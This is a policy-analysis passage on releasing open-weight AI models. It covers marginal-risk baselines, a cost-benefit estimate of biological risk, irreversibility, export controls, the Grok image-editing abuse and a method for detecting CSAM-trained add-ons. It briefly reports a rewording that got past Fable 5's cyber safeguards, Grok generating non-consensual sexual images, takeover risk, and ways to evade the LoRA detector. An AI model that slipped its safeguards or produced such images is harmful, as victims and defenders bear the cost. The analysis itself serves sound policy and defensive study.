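Suppose ten developers release models one after another, and each model adds 5 per cent to the risk that existed just before it. Each developer can truthfully call its own addition small. But the increases compound, so the ten releases together raise the risk by about 63 per cent (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). A rule that blocked any release adding more than 10 per cent would have allowed all ten.

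Developers' comparisons already form a chain of this kind. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) then included gpt-oss among its comparison models, and found that Meta's new model did no better than similar open models on chemical and biological tests. In November 2026, Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3. Each comparison may be sound, but none measures the total change in risk across the series.

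The blog post *marginal risk is bs* adds that a developer can pass a marginal test by splitting one large step into several small ones. If ten companies each add 1 per cent in a month, the total risk rises by about 10 per cent. The post compares this to a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic, and argues that nobody would excuse it just because a second laboratory was equally careless.

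The laboratory analogy fits accidents better than misuse. Two leaky laboratories give a virus two chances to escape, but an attacker who already has one capable model gains little from a second that does the same things. According to Williams and colleagues, this reply works only if the attacker knows about the first model, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing by using the two together. They doubt that all three conditions hold in practice. The conditions seem especially unlikely to hold for intimate images, because a popular new app can attract people who would never have looked for an older model.

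Williams and colleagues also describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five companies' mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each company could argue that the worker would have fallen ill without the exposure at its mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every company liable, and Williams and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning could apply when several models contribute to intimate images of one person.

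One remedy is to keep a second, fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the riskiest models already available, with a "pre-AI" one, such as the technology of 2023. It finds that developers' policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use, and recommends that developers state their choice. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend periodic reviews of whether the cumulative trend means the release threshold should change. The framework comes from Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, so at least one company that publishes open weights has endorsed the idea.

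A fixed baseline would be misleading if a developer used it alone. If the original risk is 100, and nine releases raise it to about 155 and a tenth to 163, refusing the tenth avoids only 8 points of the 63-point increase, because attackers still have the other nine models. If the tenth model only matches the ninth, refusing it may not avoid any risk, while a hospital or university loses a model it could have used. A rule that ignored existing risk would forbid that release anyway, along with a small model that repeats what Wikipedia says about viruses.

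A developer can use the current baseline to estimate what withholding a particular model would achieve. The fixed baseline shows how much risk has built up, which helps a government decide whether to spend more on defences or limit further increases. No single company can do much about the total, which is a good reason for somebody else to track it.

### Choosing the comparison

The same model can look dangerous or harmless depending on what it is compared with. Suppose an open-weight model helps novices far more than web search does, about as much as last year's best closed model, and slightly more than any other open model. Its marginal risk is large by the first comparison, about zero by the second, and small by the third.

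An open model looks most harmless when it is compared with closed ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the leading open ones. As long as open models trail, nearly every open release will pass a test that flags only models more capable than what companies already offer. But the closed model may refuse dangerous requests that a fine-tuned open model would answer. Kapoor and colleagues also caution that an assessor should check whether the closed model's safeguards work before treating it as the safer option.

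Tse and colleagues would give the most intensive review to open models that exceed the closed frontier, and apply lighter measures to those well below it. This is a reasonable way to allocate reviewers' time, but it can miss the model most useful to an attacker, because a model well below the closed frontier can still be the most capable one that anyone can run without safeguards. Their framework partly covers this case by separately suspending the release of any model that crosses a "red line" for a particular danger.

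When OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models, it applied malicious fine-tuning only to gpt-oss. An attacker could fine-tune the others too, so OpenAI probably overstated how much risk gpt-oss added, which is safer than understating it.

Reflection's trial compared users of Beam with users of Kimi K3. The company reports that Beam's users scored slightly lower, and concludes from the small sample that neither model offers novices material help. That conclusion requires a group without AI, because comparing two models can only show which one helps more.

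How much risk a release adds also depends on the attacker. Bommasani told Tech Brew that an open model may add little for a state that can build its own. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also says such actors may gain less in relative terms, but that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when a group already has specialists and advanced laboratories. It recommends reporting results separately for each kind of user.

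The relevant baseline for judging how much risk a release adds is the best tool an offender could realistically use if the developer withheld the model. For a schoolboy who wants a fake nude of a classmate, that is probably an app. For a trained biologist, it is the scientific literature and the strongest open model. Web search is a sensible baseline only for people who would otherwise rely on it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers often don't disclose the details of their evaluations, partly to avoid spreading dangerous information, which makes it hard for outsiders to check which baseline a developer used.

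### Small probabilities and very large losses

A small marginal risk can still be too great to accept, because the expected loss is the added probability multiplied by the size of the loss. If a release raises the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 30 million people by 0.1 percentage points, it causes 30,000 deaths a year in expectation. No laboratory trial could detect a change that small in the chance of an attack.

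This argument depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the true increase is 0.001 percentage points, the expected toll falls to 300, and if it is 1 point, the expected toll rises to 300,000. Someone who multiplies a guess by a huge loss can justify almost any restriction. This uncertainty is a reason to publish the range and the assumptions behind it, but not to treat a small probability as zero.

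Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their six steps can't settle such cases. The steps don't include weighing the benefits of a release against the risk it adds, and they leave out dangers nobody has thought of yet.

### Greenblatt's case against campaigning for a ban

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to weigh the harms and benefits of publishing the weights of models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4 and said it could not rule out that the model had this ability.

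He estimates about 100,000 additional deaths a year in expectation, compared with a world where no such model has open weights and closed models have good safeguards. Most of these deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thinks open weights would raise that chance by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year. That gives a little over 30,000 deaths, so his total must also include worse outcomes, such as a deadlier pandemic or one attack inspiring others. He calls the estimate quite uncertain, since it depends heavily on how many reasonably competent bioterrorists there are.

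A commenter on the post compared Greenblatt's estimate with the historical record. Epidemics killed an average of 0.0287 per cent of the world's population each year from 1900 to 2023, which would be about 2.4 million people a year at today's population. The deaths Greenblatt estimates would raise that by roughly 4 per cent. The comparison does not test his estimate, but it shows how an increase can sound small as a percentage even when it means a terrible number of deaths.

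Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubts that open weights provide that much more ordinary benefit than a hosted release. For this reason alone, he thinks publishing the weights would do more harm than good.

The risk of AI takeover, in which very powerful systems escape human control, changes Greenblatt's conclusion. He puts its probability at roughly 30 per cent, and expects takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20 per cent of humanity on average. Open weights let researchers outside the AI companies retrain models, study versions that don't refuse requests and examine the models' inner workings. They also make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt thinks these benefits probably reduce the later danger enough to outweigh the deaths from biological attacks.

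His conclusion depends almost entirely on those takeover figures. Twenty per cent of humanity is about 1.6 billion people, so if open weights reduced the later toll by just one part in 16,000, they would offset a year of his estimated pandemic deaths. Someone who thinks takeover is very unlikely, or that open weights speed up dangerous research as much as safety research, could accept all his other numbers and reach the opposite conclusion. The benefit is also even harder to measure than the harm.

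Greenblatt does not recommend publishing such models. He calls it "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and says a company that did so on its own authority would be acting aggressively. But he says people who worry mainly about takeover should not campaign against these releases, and should instead press companies to keep their safety commitments and test their models properly. He would oppose open weights once models could speed up AI research substantially, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. He also thinks the benefits of release would shrink if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

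His figure of 100,000 deaths is the difference between a world with such open models and a world with none, so the full figure doesn't apply to every release. The first open model above the threshold would account for much of it, and a tenth model of the same ability for far less. A developer considering the first release therefore has the most reason to wait, and can't justify releasing by pointing to existing open models.

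Greenblatt also recommends precautions that make sense whatever one thinks about takeover. He guesses that removing dangerous virology from the training data could cut the risk from an open model to a half or a third, although a terrorist could later train the model on that material. He thinks strict screening of DNA orders and customers could remove most of the risk at this level of capability, including the risk from models already released.

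## What can be undone after a release

The usual argument for caution with open weights is that a developer that delays publishing a model's weights can still publish them later, but cannot recall them once they are published. The argument is a good one, but "irreversible" can describe a release, a harm or a rule, and people can easily confuse the three.

Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models have "no undo button", because anyone can copy the weights and pass them on indefinitely. This is true whatever harm a model causes, whether it is an image generator or a model with knowledge of virology. The developer of a hosted model, by contrast, can withdraw it in an afternoon.

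Harms differ in how far they can be undone, from fraud losses, which a bank can sometimes refund, to deaths, which nobody can reverse. A website can take down an intimate image, and some laws require it to, but anyone who saved a copy can post it again. Quick removal limits how many people see the image, but it doesn't undo the distress of those who have already found out about it.

A government can usually lift a restriction. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on exporting certain model weights, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). In May the next administration decided not to enforce it. But users may not recover what they lost under a restriction. For example, a researcher may have abandoned a project. According to an analysis in Just Security, shutting down American open-weight development would push governments,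 universities and start-ups towards Chinese models, which they would adapt to their own languages and laws. Many would then have little reason to switch back if the restriction ended.

A release policy can therefore treat publishing weights as irreversible for both everyday harms and catastrophic risks. Whether the policy should also require a delay depends on what the developer could learn by waiting.

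### Removing old image models

Runway created Stable Diffusion 1.5 with funding from Stability AI. Soon after Runway published the model, Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take it down as a leak of its intellectual property, then reversed the request, according to the Hugging Face thread *Legal issue(s)*. The dispute was about ownership rather than abuse, but this was probably the best chance to limit the model's spread, because few people had copies yet.

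Later pressure to remove Stable Diffusion 1.5 came from Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. Thiel had found child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in the LAION-5B dataset, partly by matching its images against digital fingerprints of known abuse material, and he called for distributors to withdraw the "tainted models". Stanford's researchers had identified version 1.5 as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway removed it from Hugging Face in August 2024 and described the removal as a planned retirement of research models that the company no longer maintained.

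By then the model had been public for almost two years. The removal closed the main source of new downloads but did not affect the files people already had or the many variants they had built. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) notes that Civitai had hosted the model too. In 2026, Casper and colleagues still listed the 1.x generation among the models people commonly use for deepfakes.

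Civitai's own clean-up had a similar result. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, the site announced a ban on models designed to recreate real people. It gave uploaders short notice before removing the files, which gave users time to organise an archiving effort on the chat service Discord. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that these users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face. If several hosts had removed the files on the same day without notice, fewer copies would probably have been easily available afterwards, though some would certainly still have been.

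### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two hosted models on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and was for a small number of vetted organisations doing defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to word requests so that Fable 5 identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

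On 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to stop any foreign national from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order forced the company to disable both for all customers. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

This recall took effect immediately, which no recall of published weights could do. But it could not take back answers users had received in the previous three days, such as a list of flaws in a company's software. It also affected many people the government did not want to cut off. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency, which was using Mythos, was among those affected. On 26 June the government let about 100 organisations use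 Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the public regained access the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) counts 18 days from the order to the lifting of those controls.

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic had said on the day of the order that other public models had the same ability, and its further testing confirmed this. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight that Anthropic tested on the exploit could produce it, including Kimi K2.7, whose weights anyone can download.

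If those tests are right, the order removed an ability that people could easily get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so others can repeat the comparison. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) concludes that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available. Anthropic also objected to the government's standard, arguing that a narrow bypass should not justify "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

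CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes officials as balancing the risk of controlling too little, which helps adversaries, against the equally dire risk of controlling too much. Hosting makes both mistakes easier to correct. If the order was a mistake, users and defenders lost less than three weeks of access, a real but limited loss. If the government had been right about the danger, the same order would have cut off attackers as well. If the model's weights had been published, the order would not have cut off any of these groups.

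### What export controls can do after publication

American export rules have mostly not covered published weights. The January 2025 rule applied only to certain closed models, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that it excluded any model whose weights were public. The June 2026 order went much further for hosted models by treating remote access as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this novel. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department the power that the order relied on. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. It is rather odd that the government used its strongest measure on models that their developer could withdraw anyway.

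In October 2026, China's government proposed controls on 23 AI technologies that would cover the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology but not access through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls could stop some open releases in advance if the final version counts publishing weights as overseas deployment, but they could not recall models already abroad.

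Once weights are public, a government can still act against the businesses that distribute or run them. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, would ban models that fail a safety assessment. He quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that published weights "are shared globally in minutes", so a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy replies that most users need a platform such as Hugging Face to get the weights, or a cloud company such as Amazon to run them, and American law can reach both. He accepts that it can't easily reach offshore facilities. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also thinks export controls can work after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

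The right chokepoint depends on the harm. Removing a model from the big hosting sites mainly stops casual users, so it should do more to reduce intimate imagery than to prevent a biological attack. Denying access to cloud servers should do more to prevent an attack than to reduce the imagery. Few people own the hardware that the largest language models need, so an attacker might have to rent it, but the image generator Stable Diffusion runs on an ordinary laptop.

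Controls on access to chips could delay a more dangerous open model, but they don't remove an existing one from anyone's computer. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* describes a May 2025 policy under which companies may need a licence to supply chips for training AI models. In November 2026 the Commerce Department added an interim rule on Chinese companies' remote access to computing power, which CNAS, a Washington think tank, has analysed.

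In July 2026 Anthropic supported chip controls and opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese open models. It reasoned that people planning cyber or biological attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The argument is convincing for such attacks but less so for intimate images, because a nudify app may depend on ordinary companies for hosting and payments.

A developer that has lost control of its model can still be legally responsible for it. Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026), in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, find that under German law the individuals behind a published model may be criminally liable for supporting a user who deliberately generates CSAM with it. Their liability depends on their own intent and on details such as content moderation. Prosecution can't undo the release, but the threat of it gives developers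 a reason to be careful before they publish.

### A two-period example

A developer can't take back model weights after publishing them, so waiting can be worthwhile even when a release looks beneficial on balance. The following example uses illustrative numbers to show when this is true.

Suppose there are two periods, and the developer can publish now or wait until the second. An open release brings a benefit *b* in each period. The model is dangerous with probability *p*, in which case publishing it causes a loss *L*. If the developer waits, it learns for certain whether the model is dangerous, and publishes only if the model is safe.

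- Publishing now is worth 2*b* − *pL*.
- Waiting is worth (1 − *p*)*b*, because the developer gives up the first period's benefit and gets the second only if the model is safe.

Waiting is better when (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than 2*b* − *pL*, which simplifies to *pL* > (1 + *p*)*b*. With a 1 per cent chance of danger, waiting is better only if the loss is more than 101 times the benefit per period.

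| Loss if dangerous (*p* = 1%) | Publish now | Wait | Never publish | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50*b* | 1.5*b* | 0.99*b* | 0 | Publish now |
| 150*b* | 0.5*b* | 0.99*b* | 0 | Wait |
| 250*b* | −0.5*b* | 0.99*b* | 0 | Wait |

If the loss is 150*b*, publishing now is better than never publishing, so a developer who considered only those two choices would publish now, even though waiting is worth almost twice as much as publishing now.

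*L* is the expected loss from releasing a dangerous model, which is less than the full cost of a pandemic because such a model might never lead to one. In the earlier example, a release that made a pandemic 0.1 percentage points more likely caused 30,000 deaths in expectation, or a loss of $30 billion at $1 million per life. If *L* is that large and *p* is 1 per cent, waiting is better only if open release is worth less than about $300 million per period. At $10 million per life, the limit is about $3 billion. A popular open model could be worth more than either amount, so it isn't obvious whether to wait, even for a biological risk.

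A developer can also offer a hosted version while it waits. Then *b* is only the extra benefit of having the weights, such as running the model privately or studying it in detail, so less benefit is lost by waiting.

### When the harm is already known

If *p* is 1, the developer already knows that the model is dangerous. Publishing is worth 2*b* − *L*, and waiting is worth 0, because the developer won't publish later either. Waiting is therefore better if *L* is greater than 2*b*.

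The developer of a capable open-weight image or video model with no safeguards can be nearly certain that some people will use it to make sexual images of others. The developer would learn very little by waiting another six months. It has to decide which safeguards to add and whether the remaining harm is acceptable.

Suppose *b* is 10 and *L* is 15, so publishing without safeguards is worth 5. If filtering the training data makes the model less useful by 2 but prevents 9 of the harm, publishing the filtered model is worth 12. A delay is worthwhile if the developer uses it to build the filter, which reduces *L*. The developer may also need a few weeks to find out how quickly the filter fails when someone retrains the model.

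The calculation has an obvious moral problem because it lets the benefit to users cancel out harm to people who gain nothing from the model. Many people would reject that trade when the harm is child abuse, however large *b* is, and would want a minimum set of safeguards in every release.

When a catastrophic risk is uncertain, a developer can learn something that would change its decision by waiting. A release policy could therefore reasonably require a delay to test biological capabilities, while requiring safeguards against intimate imagery without waiting indefinitely for more evidence.

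### Whether waiting reveals the truth

The example assumes that one period is enough to find out whether the model is dangerous. Suppose instead that testing detects a dangerous model only with probability *d*, and never gives a false alarm. Waiting is then better than publishing now if *pdL* > (1 + *pd*)*b*. If *p* is 1 per cent and the tests detect half of dangerous models, the loss must exceed 201*b*.

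Real tests may be worse. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If *d* were 0.36, the loss would have to exceed about 279*b*.

However, weak tests don't make publishing safer. If the loss is 250*b* and *d* is 0.36, publishing now is worth −0.5*b*. Even after a clean test result, publishing would be worth about −0.6*b*, because the test misses so many dangerous models. The best choice is to wait for better tests before publishing. A developer could use this reasoning to delay forever, so a policy that allows delay should state what evidence would end it.

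Delaying a release also yields no information unless someone uses the time to run tests. Özcan and colleagues record that OpenAI postponed its planned open-weight model in the summer of 2025, citing safety concerns. The company published gpt-oss in August, after the malicious fine-tuning tests. This delay was much like the wait in the example, except that the tests could not permanently settle whether gpt-oss is dangerous. A model that passes every test on the day of its release can become more dangerous as attackers' tools improve, and by then nobody can recall it.

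### If a rival publishes first

The example also assumes that no rival releases an equivalent model during the wait. In 2025, Anthropic warned that its hosted model Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons. Özcan and colleagues report that DeepSeek's updated R1, whose weights were public, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. They acknowledge that these benchmarks don't measure the danger Anthropic was worried about, so R1 may not have been as capable of helping people make weapons.

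Chinese developers have continued to publish strong models. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) quotes Xi Jinping's call in July to encourage open source, but notes that Xi also called for security and control. Webster thinks the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance these aims. A developer elsewhere therefore can't be sure whether its Chinese rivals will hold off on releasing a model.

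Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a rival publishes an equivalent model during the first period. In that case, a developer that waits prevents only half of the expected harm but still gives up its own benefit. With *p* at 1 per cent, it will prefer to wait only if the loss exceeds 202*b*, twice the original figure.

The public's threshold remains 101*b*. If the rival publishes, the public gets both the benefits and the danger of its model, so it makes little difference whether the first developer waited. If the rival doesn't publish, the original calculation applies. For losses between 101*b* and 202*b*, the developer would rather publish even though the public would be better off if it waited, which is a reason not to leave the decision to the developer alone.

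A rule that made every developer wait would remove much of this conflict. Anthropic proposes mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and says the testing would have to be global to be effective. The company thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against AI-designed biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten China too.

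## How quickly each harm is noticed

A developer can withdraw a hosted model in an afternoon, but only after somebody notices that people are misusing it. The delay has four parts:

1. Release to first misuse.
2. Misuse to discovery, when someone who could act on it, such as a victim, a journalist or the developer, finds out.
3. Discovery to attribution, when investigators establish which model the offender used.
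4. Attribution to correction, when somebody takes a step that reduces further harm.

| Misuse | Release to first misuse | Misuse to discovery | Discovery to attribution | Attribution to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted image tool (Grok) | Two days at most | Hours or days for public posts | Immediate | About a week for the first limits; incomplete after five months |
| Offline image model | Days to months | When a victim finds the image, or never | Often impossible | No recall; websites can remove copies |
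| Cyberattack | Days to months | Minutes to months | Days at best | Hours or days, once someone knows the account or the flaw |
| Biological attack | Probably months or years | After people fall ill | Months, or never | Withdrawing the model would not stop an outbreak |

The ranges for cyberattacks are rough, and the biological row is guesswork because there has been no known attack of this kind.

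### Grok's image editor

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, which also owns the social network X. Users of X could ask Grok's account to alter a photograph, and the account posted the result publicly. 404 Media reported in May 2025 that people were using it to undress women in photographs, and this use increased enormously at the end of the year.

- 29 December 2025: X offered users a feature for altering real photographs, according to The Independent.
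- 31 December: Elon Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests soared. The detection company Copyleaks saw roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute that day, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*.
- 2 January 2026: French ministers reported the images to prosecutors.
- 3 January: Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, quoted a post from Grok's account that admitted "lapses in safeguards".
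- 5 January: The research group AI Forensics published an early count by Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*. Of 20,000 images that Grok had generated since 25 December, 53 per cent included people in minimal clothing. The same day, Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted X and gave it until 9 January to explain itself.
- 8 January: X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. The Independent gives the date as 9 January.
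- 10 and 11 January: Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. Both had restored access by 1 February.
- 12 January: Ofcom opened a formal investigation.
- 14 January: X announced that Grok's account would no longer show real people in revealing clothing.
- 22 January: The New York Times published two estimates of the total, its own and one from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research and campaign group.
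- 26 January: The European Commission announced its own investigation.
- 11 June: Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok had broken Canadian privacy law. A day later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still on the service.
- 14 October: Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) narrowed the British case to illegal content. Ofcom had still made no finding.

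The two January estimates measured different things. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. The Times ran 525,000 of the later images through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. It concluded that at least 41 per cent of the posts, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women.

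The Center for Countering Digital Hate examined a random sample of 20,000 images and classed 65 per cent as sexualised, which implies a total of just over three million sexualised images. Its count included men and children, and anyone in swimwear or underwear. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, so the group estimated a total of more than 23,000. With sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Some of these images may not meet a legal definition of CSAM. Neither estimate measured consent, and some users presumably altered pictures of themselves.

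Journalists and researchers noticed the images within days because they were public, and the model that made them was already known. Correction took longer. Based on the Times' average of about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, acting on 3 January instead of 8 January could have prevented roughly a million.

The first corrections were also incomplete. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards, and that the separate Grok app and website still made sexual images in private. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January.

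Outsiders could see much less of what people did in the Grok app. The Internet Watch Foundation found that someone had used it to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom could not investigate the standalone service for producing illegal images because the Online Safety Act did not cover that kind of generation. Other hosted tools have this problem too. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites WIRED's finding that people had used ChatGPT and Gemini to strip women in photographs down to bikinis. Those pictures appear in private chats, where no outside group can count them as one counted Grok's posts.

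The harm was therefore discovered quickly because of public posting more than hosting. xAI could have monitored the private images too, but a host has to look for a harm to notice it. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. None of the three annual risk reports X had filed under EU law assessed Grok. Legislators in Britain and the EU have since passed laws against nudification tools, but the Commission's investigation was still unresolved on 3 December 2026.

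### Images made offline

Someone who runs an image model at home sends no requests to its developer. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) lists the indirect signals that remain, such as download counts, the base model an uploader names, and sample images on hosting sites. Uploaders can easily falsify much of this information, and it disappears when they move to private forums.

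Finding manipulated sexual images depends mostly on victims, a complaint that Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) make about the EU's rules in *Targeted and Ignored*. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online, and another finding was that 22 members were listed on pages that placed a link to a nudify tool beside their biography or portrait. The headline total of 50 members also includes old search results for images that may be gone or may never have existed. This kind of search works for politicians because their names are public and people post the images for others to find, but it would not find a picture that a schoolboy shows his friends on a phone.

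Even after a victim finds an image, nobody may learn which model made it, because people who share these images rarely say how they made them. Some developers watermark their model's output with a faint signal that identifies the source. Mai and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether fine-tuning removes the watermark. A watermark can help police who have seized a computer, but the developer still won't learn about images that never leave the owner's machine.

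Correcting a harm can take years. Journalists uncovered a Reddit forum for face-swapped pornography in December 2017, and Reddit banned it two months later. Many members moved to another site, MrDeepFakes, which stayed open until 2025.

### Cyberattacks and biological misuse

How soon a victim discovers a cyberattack depends on what the attacker wants. An extortionist has to contact the victim to get paid, while a spy tries to stay hidden for as long as possible. Finding out which model the attacker used is harder. Within days, OpenAI identified its own models as the source of the Hugging Face intrusion, but the models were running in OpenAI's tests. An attacker who runs a downloaded model leaves no record with the developer.

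Biological misuse of a model would probably take a long time to happen, to detect and to trace. A model could be public for years before anyone overcame the practical obstacles to using it this way. The first sign might be patients with an unusual illness. Investigators would then have to establish that the outbreak was deliberate, find the person responsible, and recover a computer or chat records showing which model was used. By then, the developer might have replaced that model several times.

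### Why developers cannot test for CSAM by making it

A developer can test for most kinds of misuse before release by attempting them itself, as OpenAI did when it retrained gpt-oss. Outsiders can test hosted tools in the same way. Mai and colleagues describe a study in which researchers tried to get 155 face-swap services to put a face into a nude image, and 70 per cent did so.

*Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari et al., 2026) explains that in the United States and several other jurisdictions, it is illegal to test a model for CSAM by trying to generate it, whatever the tester's purpose and whether or not the attempt succeeds. The first person to learn that a new image model can produce CSAM may therefore be an offender. Checking the training data helps but cannot replace a test, because a model can combine what it learned from ordinary pictures of children and from adult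 pornography.

In England and Wales, section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 creates an exemption that lets the government authorise organisations to test whether a system can produce child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate imagery. In November 2026, Mai and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote that the exemption was not yet in operation. They found no equivalent in American federal or state law.

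A developer may lawfully ask its model questions about dangerous pathogens before release, but is unlikely to see an attack afterwards. The most direct way to test whether a model can produce CSAM is a crime, though evidence of this misuse accumulates soon after release.

### Testing without producing images

In April 2026, Suriyakumar and colleagues proposed a way to screen LoRAs without producing any pictures. LoRAs are small add-on files that adapt an image model to a particular subject or style. Offenders make and exchange them for abuse material, sometimes of a particular child.

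The image generators in question start with random noise and remove it in steps until a picture remains. The method, called Gaussian probing, feeds random noise to a model with the add-on attached and gives it no written prompt. At each step, the software records the activity inside chosen layers of the model. It never turns the result into an image. For each layer, the software then averages the recordings:

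Φ = (1/*mT*) Σ *H*(*j*, *t*)

Here *H*(*j*, *t*) is the internal activity for noise sample *j* at step *t*, *m* is the number of noise samples, and *T* is the number of steps. The sum covers every sample and step. Researchers train a simple classifier on add-ons of known type, and it learns which averages are associated with abuse material.

The researchers compared about 1,000 ordinary and adult add-ons from Civitai with add-ons specialised for CSAM. Authorised organisations held the CSAM add-ons, and the researchers never possessed them.

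| Base model | CSAM add-ons | Share detected | Ordinary add-ons wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 100% | Under 1% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 34 | 100% | Under 1% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 100% | 4.21% |

These are very good results, but the samples are small. Detecting 18 of 18 files is consistent with a true miss rate of about 15 per cent, and detecting 74 of 74 with a rate of about 4 per cent. If a site screened 200,000 harmless add-ons a month, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would flag 2,000 of them. The classifier also flagged a few per cent of the adult add-ons as CSAM, though some of those may have been trained on it.

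An offender could try to disguise an add-on by rescaling its weights, which changes the file but not what the add-on does. The researchers tried this with adult add-ons and scored each classifier by the probability that it ranks a random adult add-on above a random ordinary one (0.5 is no better than guessing). With rescaling, the score fell from 0.920 to 0.832 for a simpler classifier that reads the raw weights and rose from 0.924 to 0.943 for Gaussian probing. The researchers did not test other disguises, and they invite people who find weaknesses to report them privately.

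The method detects only add-ons trained directly on abuse material. It can miss harmless-looking add-ons that produce abuse material when combined. The researchers have not shown that it works on a new base model, so developers cannot yet use it to decide whether to release one. It is more useful to hosting platforms, which could screen files at upload instead of waiting for complaints.

### Two calculations about delay and silence

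Suppose people use a hosted tool to make 1,000 harmful images a day. If nobody notices for 9 days and the developer then takes 5 days to restrict the tool, users will have made 14,000 images. Cutting a day from either interval would prevent 1,000 of them.

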